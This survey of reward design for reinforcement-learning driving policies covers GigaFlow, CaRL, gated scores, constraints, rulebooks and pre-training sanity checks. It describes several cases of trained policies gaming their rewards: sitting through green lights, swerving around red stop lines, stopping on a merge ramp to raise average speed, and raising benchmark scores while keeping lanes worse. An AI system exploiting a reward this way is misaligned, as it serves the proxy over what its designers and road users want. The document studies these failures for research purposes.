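*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent reward with many terms, used in GigaFlow, a simulator built at Apple. In self-play, one policy controls all the vehicles in a simulated town and learns from all their experience. Training covered 1.6 billion km and used no human driving data. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such policies and two policies trained with fixed reward weights. The complex set of weights copies the values GigaFlow uses for safe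 driving but omits the red-light term, and the simple set keeps only three terms.

| Term | GigaFlow, range in training | GigaFlow's safe setting and the complex set | Simple set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collision, before a surcharge for speed | 0 to 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 (GigaFlow only) | none |
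| Each breach of a comfort limit | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Facing along the lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Staying near the lane's centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 | 0 |
| Reversing, per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Driving forwards, per second | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Being in motion, per second | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | 0 |

In the safe setting, a collision at 10 metres per second loses the car 4 points, the same as the reward for reaching four waypoints. The penalty for time is so small that a car would have to drive for 11 hours to lose 1 point. The pressure to hurry comes almost entirely from the discount factor, which is 0.999 for each step of 0.3 seconds. A delay of one minute is 200 steps and reduces the value of every later reward by 18%. A designer who treats the discount factor as a technical setting has therefore decided how strongly to discourage delay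 without noticing.

The value lost by waiting can exceed the penalty for running a red light. Suppose four waypoints lie just beyond the light. Waiting 100 seconds would reduce their value by about 1.1 points, more than the 1-point penalty for crossing the line. To limit this incentive, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights in training to 10 seconds or less, and they found that the trained cars also waited at much longer ones.

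A single GigaFlow policy beat the previous best results on three established benchmarks without using their driving data. When every simulated car had the safe setting, they averaged over 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with people who are careless or drunk.

The reward alone doesn't explain these results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used a closely related reward on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with two models a tenth the size of GigaFlow's. The models trained on 57 and 630 years of driving and scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on the test routes of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. GigaFlow trained on 9,500 years and scored 93.

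Some of their cars also ran red lights without incurring the penalty. It applied when a car crossed a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so these cars swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. They propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. As far as they know, GigaFlow's red-light term was very similar, yet its cars hardly ever ran red lights.

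Even a long reward leaves out much of what people expect on the road. In 63 tests at junctions where a side road met a main road, the cars from Tartu never collided, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way. The reward penalised collisions but had no term for which car should go first. Such a term is hard to write, and Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce conventions that are effective but incompatible with people, so they add a little human driving data to the training.

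The benchmark also showed that the policy trained with the simple set coped poorly with unfamiliar traffic. In busy traffic, it caused a collision in 0.5% of drives among copies of itself, 4% among cars following a standard rule-based model, and 21% among replayed human drivers, who could not react to it. Its rides were also uncomfortable, scoring about 25 to 30 out of 100 for comfort. The complex set did no better at avoiding collisions in unfamiliar traffic, and the gap between its collision rates among copies and among rule-based cars was even wider. Adding reward terms can specify how a car should drive, but it doesn't prepare the car for drivers unlike those it trained with.

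### A short reward built on route completion

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue for the opposite approach, a reward with a single source of points. They first trained cars with the reward from Roach, an earlier CARLA planner, which scores speed, position and direction against targets from hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is 0, so a stationary car earns the full reward for speed at every step. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but after training they still slowed down as they approached a green light.

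In CaRL, the reward for a step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step. Each $p_i$ is a factor between 0 and 1 for a minor violation such as speeding, and equals 1 if there is none. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, a car that covered 2% of the route while speeding would earn 1 point instead of 2. A collision ends the drive, and the car also loses $T = 1$ point. Since the whole route is worth 100 points, waiting at lights can't earn anything extra.

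The drawback is that the number of points a vehicle loses in a collision depends on where it happens, even though a collision late in the route is no less serious for a passenger or pedestrian. A vehicle that collides after 30% of the route loses 71 points, the 70 it could still have earned plus the penalty of 1. In the last 1% of the route, it loses at most 2.

Short rewards give the algorithm less guidance, so Jaeger and colleagues tested whether it could learn from them. They varied the mini-batch size, the number of driving steps used for each policy update. With 256 steps, cars trained on Roach's reward had a driving score of 34 and cars trained on CaRL's had 21. With 1,024 steps, Roach's score fell to 2 and CaRL's rose to 38. The cars trained on Roach's reward had learned to stand still on many routes, which earned high rewards for position and direction.

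At its best setting, the short reward was only 4 points better, and results varied by 3 to 7 points between training runs. Its main advantage was that it still worked with large mini-batches, which make it practical to train on many computers at once. With 300 million steps, CaRL scored 64, which is 42 points above Roach with its original settings, partly because CaRL had 30 times as much training data. A rule-based planner with advance knowledge of the test scenarios still scored higher, at 73.

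A longer reward scored higher on nuPlan, the benchmark built from recorded human driving. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the factors for comfort, speeding and time to collision with additive terms, weighted in the proportions nuPlan itself uses for scoring. With this change and twice the training data, the score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1. In preliminary experiments on CARLA, the same change to the reward made driving worse, because a car could collect the additive terms by never setting off. This seldom happens in nuPlan because cars start each test already moving at a human driver's speed.

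### Gates, limits and priorities

Multiplication solves a problem from the previous section, where no weighted sum could score a drive 1 for arriving without a collision and 0 otherwise. If $g$ is 1 for arriving and $c$ is 1 for colliding, the product $g(1-c)$ gives the right score in all four cases. Each factor works as a gate: if one is 0, nothing else counts. The benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues scores drives in this way, as do nuPlan and the related PDM Score:

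$$S = g\,(1-c)\,(1-o)\,(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{direction}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}})$$

Here $c$ counts only collisions that the car caused, and $o$ is 1 if it left the road. A car that arrives safely with 0.4 for comfort, 0.8 for direction and 0.9 for lane position scores 0.75. If the same car causes a collision on the way, it scores 0.

Gates, like a fixed collision penalty, don't account for how serious a failure is. They also bring back the original learning problem, because an untrained car fails every drive and always scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the factor above 0 for any violation that an untrained car can't avoid, such as discomfort.

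Designers can avoid the learning problem by applying the gates after training. Distelzweig and colleagues combined their simple policy with a rule-based planner. When all the planner's candidate trajectories fail, the software takes the policy's eight most likely actions, simulates each for one second and chooses the one that scores best on the formula above. In busy traffic with rule-based cars, the combination scored 57 out of 100, compared with 45 for the policy alone and 24 for the planner alone.

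A constraint sets a limit on harm instead of a price. The designers keep a separate safety cost $C$, such as the number of hard brakes, and look for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected cost is at most $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

The usual method trains the car on $G - \lambda C$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as training proceeds. If the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and if it is below, $\lambda$ falls, though never below 0:

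$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)\big)$$

In the delivery van example, squeezing past saves 10 seconds but leads to a hard brake half the time. The return is minus the time taken, and the limit is 0.2 hard brakes per drive. With $\lambda = 0$ the van always squeezes past and averages 0.5 hard brakes per drive, 0.3 over the limit, so with a step size $\eta$ of 10 the multiplier rises by 3 each round. After seven rounds it reaches 21 and the van starts to wait, because squeezing past is only worthwhile while $\lambda$ is below 20. The multiplier then hovers around 20, so the limit implies a weight of 20 seconds for each hard brake.

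A limit such as one hard brake in five drives is easier to discuss with a regulator than a weight. But the limit applies to the average across drives, so in this example the car can meet it by squeezing past on 40% of them. A limit on deaths also requires the same estimates of tiny probabilities as a weight on deaths.

A strict priority order allows no trade at all between levels. The designers rank the rules and measure how badly each drive violates each one. If $v_k$ is the violation of the rule with rank $k$, drive A is better than drive B when

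$$v_k(A) < v_k(B) \quad \text{and} \quad v_j(A) = v_j(B) \ \text{for all } j < k$$

Suppose the top rule is to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room, the next is to stay in the lane and the last is to arrive quickly. If squeezing past the van would leave a cyclist only 1.2 metres, the car waits, even if that takes an hour. It would cross the lane marking to give the cyclist more room, since staying in the lane ranks lower.

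In 2019 Censi and colleagues proposed a more flexible version for self-driving cars, called rulebooks. A rulebook can leave some rules unranked relative to each other. If one drive is better on one of these rules and worse on another, the rulebook doesn't rank the two drives. A company or a regulator can add rankings later without overturning the existing ones.

Strict priorities work best for violations that are clearly present or absent. But every car on the road has some chance of hitting somebody, so a car whose top priority was to minimise that chance would stay parked. Designers therefore have to set a threshold below which the risk counts as zero, and to do so they must decide how much risk is acceptable for the sake of making a journey.

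### One policy for many weightings

All these methods require the designers to settle some numbers before training. GigaFlow postpones part of that choice, as multi-objective reinforcement learning does. At the start of each simulated drive, every vehicle draws its own weights at random from the ranges in the table. The policy receives them as an input $w$ along with the situation, and training maximises the average return over all weightings:

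$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi(a \mid s,\, w)} \Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t R_w(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \Big] \Big]$$

After training, an operator chooses a driving style by setting $w$. A car with a low red-light penalty is more likely to run red lights, and one with a low weight on facing along the lane may make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it.

Random weights also make training traffic more varied, because no vehicle can see the others' weights. In the Tartu experiment, where collision weights ranged from 0 to 1, pairs with at least one vehicle weighted below 0.1 made up about 19% of all pairs but accounted for 49% of the collisions. Careful cars have to learn to deal with reckless ones, which may be why GigaFlow handled unfamiliar traffic better than the policies with fixed weights.

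Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy of this kind, then changed one number at a time to see whether each did what its name suggests:

| Change to the normal style | Main effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed threshold from 20 to 10 m/s | Average speed falls from 9.0 to 6.7 m/s | Comfort breaches rise from 0.6 to 4.8 per drive |
| Collision weight from 3 to 0.3 | Drives with an at-fault collision rise from 3.7% to 4.9% | Slightly higher speed |
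| Comfort weight from 0.015 to 0 | Comfort breaches rise from 0.6 to 5.1 per drive | Average speed rises by 0.8 m/s |
| Weight on facing along the lane from 0.013 to 0.00025 | None | None |

Most of the numbers affect the behaviour they are meant to, but it is hard to guess by how much. Dividing the collision weight by ten raised collisions by only a third, probably because a crash also prevents the car from reaching its goal. The researchers' cautious style, with a low speed threshold and large gaps, was less comfortable than their normal one because the car kept braking to stay within its limits. An operator would have to measure what each setting does before offering it to passengers.

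Learning many styles at once may also take more experience. Jaeger and colleagues report that CaRL scored 93.1 on nuPlan after a billion steps, close to the 93.8 GigaFlow reached after a trillion. The two used similar amounts of computing, because GigaFlow's simulator is much faster. Designers using the method still have to choose weights, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning them until the car drives like a good human driver.

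The same network can also drive recklessly under some settings of its input weights, so an operator who gives passengers a comfort slider would need to lock the weights on collisions and running red lights.

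## Checking a reward function before training

Designers can find many faults in a reward function with pencil and paper, before any car trains on it. In a paper first posted in 2021, Knox and colleagues set out eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four in the table proves that the reward has a fault, while failing one of the other four is a warning that something may be wrong.

| Check | Sign of failure | Meaning | Repair |
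|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a way of driving, not an outcome, and nobody has shown that it is harmless | Fault | Define the true reward separately, use a safe shaping method, or drop the term |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return | Fault | Change the reward until the rankings agree |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores well at a collision rate people would refuse | Fault | Change the weights until the tolerated risk matches what people accept |
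| Loopholes | Bad driving raises the return | Fault | Remove the points for it |
| Missing attributes | No term measures an outcome that matters | Warning | Add one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning | Remove the overlap |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well | Warning | Tune only separate shaping terms, or correct what the reward measures |
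| Incomplete description | A reward term, discount factor, step length or ending condition is missing from the write-up | Warning | Write out the whole problem and the reasons for each choice |

### Going through the terms

To find unsafe shaping, designers first identify the shaping terms. A penalty for changing lanes is one, because nobody minds a lane change in itself. The penalty discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian at the kerb is behaving unpredictably. Designers then need to either use a safe method, such as potential-based shaping, or argue persuasively that the term does no harm.

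A fuel penalty measures a real outcome but is open to the same objection, because it discourages accelerating even to avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues reply that with correct weights, the fuel would count for so little next to the collision that the effect would be negligible. Trading one real outcome for another can leave people better off overall, whereas points for staying in the middle of the lane can accumulate while everything people care about gets worse.

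To test for a loophole, the designers compute the return of a drive that includes bad behaviour, then remove that behaviour, changing as little else as possible, and compute the return again. If the return falls, there is probably a loophole. For example, the car on its way to the station earned 650 points with its 40 laps of the block and would have earned 250 without them. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another term worth testing, a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car would keep collecting this bonus. Before training, designers can only test for loopholes they think of, and trained cars find others.

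Designers can find missing attributes by comparing the reward formula with a list of everything that matters about a drive. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the rewards they reviewed consistently left out economic outcomes such as fuel use, which means a vehicle would get the same score however much fuel it wasted.

Redundant penalties are harder to spot. Suppose a reward in dollars has one penalty for collisions and another for repairs, and a bump does $3,000 of damage to the car. If both penalties include the damage, the reward counts it as $6,000. Neither penalty can simply be deleted, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car itself, then dropping the last part.

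### A crash against a parked car

People find it hard to score a drive, but they can often easily say which of two drives is better. The preference check uses pairs on which nearly everyone would agree. For example, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car.

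Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each 1% of the route completed and subtracts 20 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 20 = 30, and a car that stays parked scores 0. The parked car should score higher, which requires a collision penalty above 50.

A reward can pass this check and still tolerate a great deal of danger. The indifference check therefore adds a successful trip and looks for the success rate $p$ at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

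$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a successful trip scores +100, a crash −900 and staying parked 0. If $p$ is the probability that a trip succeeds rather than ending in a crash, driving and parking score the same on average when $100p - 900(1-p) = 0$, so $p = 0.9$. Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten.

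Few people have an opinion about success rates per trip, so Knox and colleagues convert them into distance. At 90% there are nine successful trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the route. For a route of length $L$, this gives

$$\text{km per collision} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\Big) \times L$$

On a 10 km trip, that is one collision per 95 km (9.5 × 10). According to the figure given earlier, American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

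To raise the break-even point to one collision per million km, the designers would have to make each crash cancel out 99,999.5 successful trips. Each of those trips earns 100 points, so a crash has to score about −10 million.

When a parked car scores 0 and points come only from progress, dividing the collision penalty by the points earned per kilometre gives the distance of driving that one crash cancels. In this example each kilometre earns 10 points, so a penalty of 950 (enough to turn the 50 points earned before the crash into −900) cancels 95 km, while a penalty of 20 cancels only 2 km. A car that crashes halfway through every trip drives 5 km per crash, so with the penalty of 20 it still outscores a parked one.

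Parking is only one of the safe choices to compare with. In the station example, ignoring hard braking, the car could wait behind the van for a return of −200 or squeeze past for −190. With a collision penalty of 950, squeezing past scores higher on average whenever the chance of a collision is below 10/950, or about 1%. Lowering that threshold to one in a million again requires a penalty of 10 million.

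### Nineteen papers

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. These included every such paper they had found in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from venues that specialise in driving. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and had to ask the authors for details because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length.

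Thirteen of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as points for overtaking or penalties for not steering straight, and two more arguably did. Eight of the thirteen came from papers in the close study, and none of those papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One team, working on a racing video game, did notice that its cars failed to take the best line through bends partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

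The researchers could calculate nine of the ten rewards for the crash and the parked car. The tenth was for a task in which collisions appeared impossible. The table shows six of the nine. Points mean something different in each row, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Task and route length | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, the original CARLA reward, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
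| Roundabout, 125 m | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway, 1 km | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving with a target speed, 1 km | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Junction, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Under seven of the nine rewards, the crash scored higher than the parked car. In the original CARLA reward, a metre of progress earns 1 point, while completely wrecking the car loses only 0.00002. In the fourth row, the parked car loses points every second for missing its target speed, until its score falls below that of a crash. One of the seven was the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet road-safety standards. A less detailed look at the papers they did not study closely suggested a similar proportion of failures.

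Only the junction and crowd rewards ranked the crash below parking. The break-even point was one collision per 110 metres for the junction reward and one per 1.02 km for the crowd reward.

For comparison, the researchers estimated how far a drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives per police-reported collision, assuming 37 times the crash risk of a sober driver of that age. Since the law lets sober teenagers drive but forbids drunk driving, the two rates give a very rough idea of the risk American society accepts. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as the drunk teenager would outscore a parked car. Under the strictest reward, the one for the crowd, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager before parking scored higher.

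These results depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. They assumed near-perfect driving up to the crash, and a 1 km route where a paper gave too little information to estimate one. They expect other reasonable assumptions to change the numbers but not the overall result, which is plausible when the shortfall is a factor of 2,000.

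### Why designers keep the penalty low

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties light, since a heavy one can teach the car not to move. Jaeger and colleagues give this reason for the small collision penalty in CaRL. Suppose an untrained car crashes halfway through every 10 km trip. With 1 point for each 1% of the route, it earns 50 points before each crash, so any penalty above 50 makes it better off parked. But the penalty must exceed 50 to pass the preference check, so no penalty can both pass the check and make driving worthwhile for this car.

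Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the task with the training. The true reward describes what people want and shouldn't change as the car improves, but how strongly a penalty discourages driving depends on how well the car currently drives. They propose starting with a low collision penalty and raising it in stages to its true value. In the example, the penalty could be 40 while the car manages 5 km between collisions, 9,000 once it manages 1,000 km, and 10 million once it exceeds a million km. The low early penalties are a temporary form of shaping, so the best policy at the end is the best one under the true reward. Starting from a policy that already drives fairly well would also help.

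They did not test this and listed it as future work. The last stages look the hardest because a good car collides so rarely that the algorithm has little to learn from. At one collision per million km, even the 1.6 billion km that GigaFlow simulated would contain only about 1,600 collisions.

### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used some form of trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched the car drive, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

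Tuning a reward function by trial and error probably does some good. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers they reviewed, perhaps because the designers had noticed them and tuned them away. But the tuned weights fit the conditions under which they were tuned and may not suit others. The researchers also suspect that designers tend to train the final car for longer than the trial versions, which gives flaws that the trials never exposed time to emerge. And if a team uses the tuned reward to compare several algorithms, the algorithm used during tuning has an unfair advantage.

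Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. Designers may tune shaping terms that they keep separate from the true reward, since those terms are part of the training method. They may also change the true reward when watching the car changes their minds about what they want. For example, an engineer who sees a car brake harshly and realises that comfort matters improves the reward by adding a term for it. But halving the collision penalty because the car won't set off only makes the task easier for the learner.

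In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), the weights for a junction controller still came from "preliminary empirical tuning across repeated training runs", with priority given to avoiding collisions. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), a model that processes images and text suggests the reward terms and a range of values for each, such as 80 to 100 points for arriving and 0.01 to 0.05 for progress. The model's explanation, that arriving is the main aim and should earn the most, justifies rewarding arrival more than progress but not the specific values.

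### Doing the checks by hand

Abouelazm and colleagues looked for ways to validate a driving reward and found no comprehensive framework, only these eight manual checks. They argue that the checks are hard to carry out because driving is so complex that it is impractical to work out by hand whether a reward ever encourages bad behaviour. They call for an automatic framework and suggest building it on programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

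The objection is convincing for loopholes, which can occur in any of countless situations. It is weaker for the crash and the parked car, where the calculation takes a few lines once the numbers are available. Mistakes are still easy to make, however. The appendix by Knox and colleagues gives the crash in the crowd a return of −516, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The table above has the corrected value, which matches their final figure of 1.02 km. With −516, the break-even point would have been 0.2 km. Designers could avoid such mistakes by storing pairs of drives that people have already ranked and having a program recompute the returns whenever someone changes a weight.

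### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

The papers in the survey are several years old, so it is worth running the same two checks on a newer reward. In CaRL, each 1% of the route earns 1 point and a collision loses 1. Assume that the car commits no minor violations, that there is no discount, and that the route is 1.5 km long, the middle of the range on the benchmark Jaeger and colleagues used. The returns are then:

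- crash halfway: 50 − 1 = +49
- parked: 0
- success: +100

The crash scores higher than the parked car, so the reward fails the preference check. The indifference check has no valid answer, because $0 = 100p + 49(1-p)$ gives a negative success rate. One point is worth 15 metres of this route, so driving outscores parking for any car that averages more than 15 metres between collisions. For driving and parking to break even at one collision per million km, the collision penalty would have to be about 67 million points.

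Other recent reward functions have similar problems. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car earns 1 point per metre and loses 40 for a crash, so crashing after more than about 40 metres scores more than staying parked. The best car completed only 49% of its drives but averaged 217 points, while a car parked in the middle of its lane would score 0. Readers can't calculate the exact break-even point because the paper omits both the points for success and the length of the route.

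*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these numbers alone, a car that arrived on three drives and hit a pedestrian on five others would score zero, the same as a parked car. The reward also includes points for speed and progress, which would raise the moving car's score further. The penalty for leaving the road is also 15 points, so hitting another car scores higher than swerving off the road to avoid it.

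Some newer designs do rank the crash below parking. The simple reward that Distelzweig and colleagues tested gives 1 point for reaching the goal, nothing for partial progress, and −1.5 for a collision at 10 metres per second. The break-even success rate is 60%, or three arrivals for every two crashes, so this reward passes the preference check but still allows far too much risk. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision replaces the points from the current 3.2-second segment of driving with −5. A crash therefore always scores below standing still within that segment, although points from earlier segments still count.

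Sisask and colleagues wanted some reckless drivers in the training traffic of their Tartu simulation, so they gave the cars random reward weights, some of which fail the preference check. A car with a collision weight of 0.1 loses only 0.2 points for a crash at 10 metres per second, less than the 0.25 it earns for each waypoint. When training weights are random, the weights to check are the ones the operator will use on the road.

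A car trained on a reward that fails these checks can still drive carefully. CaRL hit fewer vehicles and pedestrians than the other reinforcement-learning planners Jaeger and colleagues tested. The cars Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained in GigaFlow also had very few incidents, despite a small collision penalty. In both simulators, a car can usually finish its route without hitting anything, and finishing earns more than crashing. A CaRL car gets 49 points for crashing halfway and 100 for arriving, so once it has learned to arrive safely, it gains nothing by crashing.

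The size of the collision penalty matters when the car can't have both safety and progress. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the road halfway along the route. A CaRL car that waits earns nothing more. If it tries to squeeze past, it earns another 50 points if it succeeds and loses 1 if it hits something, so trying scores higher on average if the chance of a collision is below 50/51, or about 98%. With a penalty of 10 million points, trying would score higher only if that chance were below about 5 in a million.

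## Testing the trained vehicle against what the reward leaves out

Checks before training miss some faults, so designers also have to watch how the trained car drives and measure outcomes that the reward omits. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such a case in a simulated motorway merge. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, while a trained policy controlled the acceleration of the autonomous cars. The researchers chose short journeys with little acceleration as the true objective. The proxy reward replaced journey time with the cars' average speed.

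Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the motorway far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for them.

Suppose ten cars travel at 20 metres per second while one of them merges. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the other nine speed up to 25. The mean speed rises from 20 to 22.5, so the proxy reward improves. Over 2 km, each car took 100 seconds before. Now nine cars take 80 seconds each, and if the stuck car counts as 1,000 seconds, the mean travel time rises to 172 seconds. The mean travel time is worse than before if the stuck car takes more than 280 seconds. A tester who averages only completed journeys would miss this, because the mean for those nine cars falls to 80 seconds.

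### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues distinguish three faults in a proxy reward. Its weights are wrong if it measures the right outcomes but gives them the wrong relative importance. Its concept is wrong if it measures a substitute for an outcome people care about, such as speed instead of journey time. Its scope is wrong if it measures an outcome only in some places or at some times. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

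They tested four faulty rewards in traffic, using the merge and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one:

| Fault | Proxy reward | Did the true objective suffer? | Sudden change with network size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No | No |
| Wrong weights | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong concept | Uses average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
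| Wrong scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

A designer can't predict how much harm a faulty reward will do from the kind of fault, since only one of the two rewards with wrong weights did harm. The study also covered a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game, and five of its nine faulty rewards overall led to policies that did badly on the true objective.

### Stronger optimisers and sudden changes

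The researchers varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and do worse on the true objective. In four of the nine cases the change was abrupt. The cars merged when the network was below a certain size and stopped on the ramp when it was above that size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A developer extrapolating from tests of small networks would not have predicted the change, so a team that enlarges its network needs to repeat the tests even if the reward function has not changed.

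Finer control had a similar effect in traffic. The researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. As they made the step smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true objective got worse. More capable policies don't always do worse on the true objective, though. In the video game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally improved the real game score too, because they flew better.

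A proxy can agree with the true objective on a sample of drives and still have such problems. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between the two over 30 simulated runs, once for a policy early in training and once for the trained policy. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive even though the policy had hacked the reward. The exception was the merge with average speed, where it was negative. The rank correlations reported earlier for EARS have the same limitation, because they apply only to the 500 drives in the sample, and a trained car may drive unlike any of them.

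### A benchmark score as a reward

Developers of planners for real roads can't measure the true objective, so they usually rely on a benchmark score. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced one of the most widely used, the PDM Score, along with a benchmark of difficult situations from recorded human driving. The planner receives sensor data once and commits to a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers the car along that trajectory while everyone else on the road repeats their recorded movements. The score for one scene is

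$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

If either of the first two factors is 0, the whole score is 0. $NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. $EP$ is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. $TTC$ is 1 if the car always keeps a minimum time to collision, and $C$ is 1 if its acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

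Researchers usually multiply the score by 100. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and passes every other check gets (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 91.7 points. The same car would get 75 if it exceeded a comfort limit, 45.8 if it hit a traffic cone, or 0 if it left the road. On the benchmark's filtered scenes, recorded human driving scores about 95, and a car that keeps its speed and direction scores 22.

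The formula applies to each scene separately, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to averages. Suppose a car drives perfectly in one scene and leaves the road in the next, where it scores zero for progress but passes the other tests. Its average score is 50, but putting the average of each term into the formula gives about 40.

Teams that once used the PDM Score only to compare planners now also train on it. They first train a planner to imitate human drivers, then use reinforcement learning with that score, or something close to it, as the reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a higher score still means better driving after such training.

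### Driving against traffic without losing points

The PDM Score gives no weight to driving in the right direction. To test how much this matters, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of trajectories on the same road. One followed the middle of the route. The other had the same speeds but ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side, where the map showed oncoming traffic. They kept only pairs in which both trajectories stayed on the road, caused no collision, made almost equal progress and had identical results for time to collision and comfort.

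This left 42 pairs in 37 scenes. On average, the wrong-way cars travelled 8.8 metres against the traffic, but the mean difference in score was only 0.002 points out of 100. If driving direction had been a gate, as staying on the road is, the same cars would have lost about 80 points.

The researchers constructed these trajectories, so the test proves only that a car could drive this way without losing points. To find out whether trained cars do, they compared published planners before and after reinforcement learning on about 12,000 scenes. ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD are planners built on models that process images and text.

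| Planner | PDM Score | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Heading jitter, radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

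A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the middle of its lane for about two seconds, not counting junctions. Heading jitter measures how unevenly the planned direction changes from one half-second to the next. Both ReCogDrive planners gained 3 to 4 points on the PDM Score, but they kept to their lanes less well and planned much more erratic paths. Their direction scores fell only slightly, so training did not leave them regularly driving the wrong way. Qwen-Drive's direction score showed no statistically reliable change.

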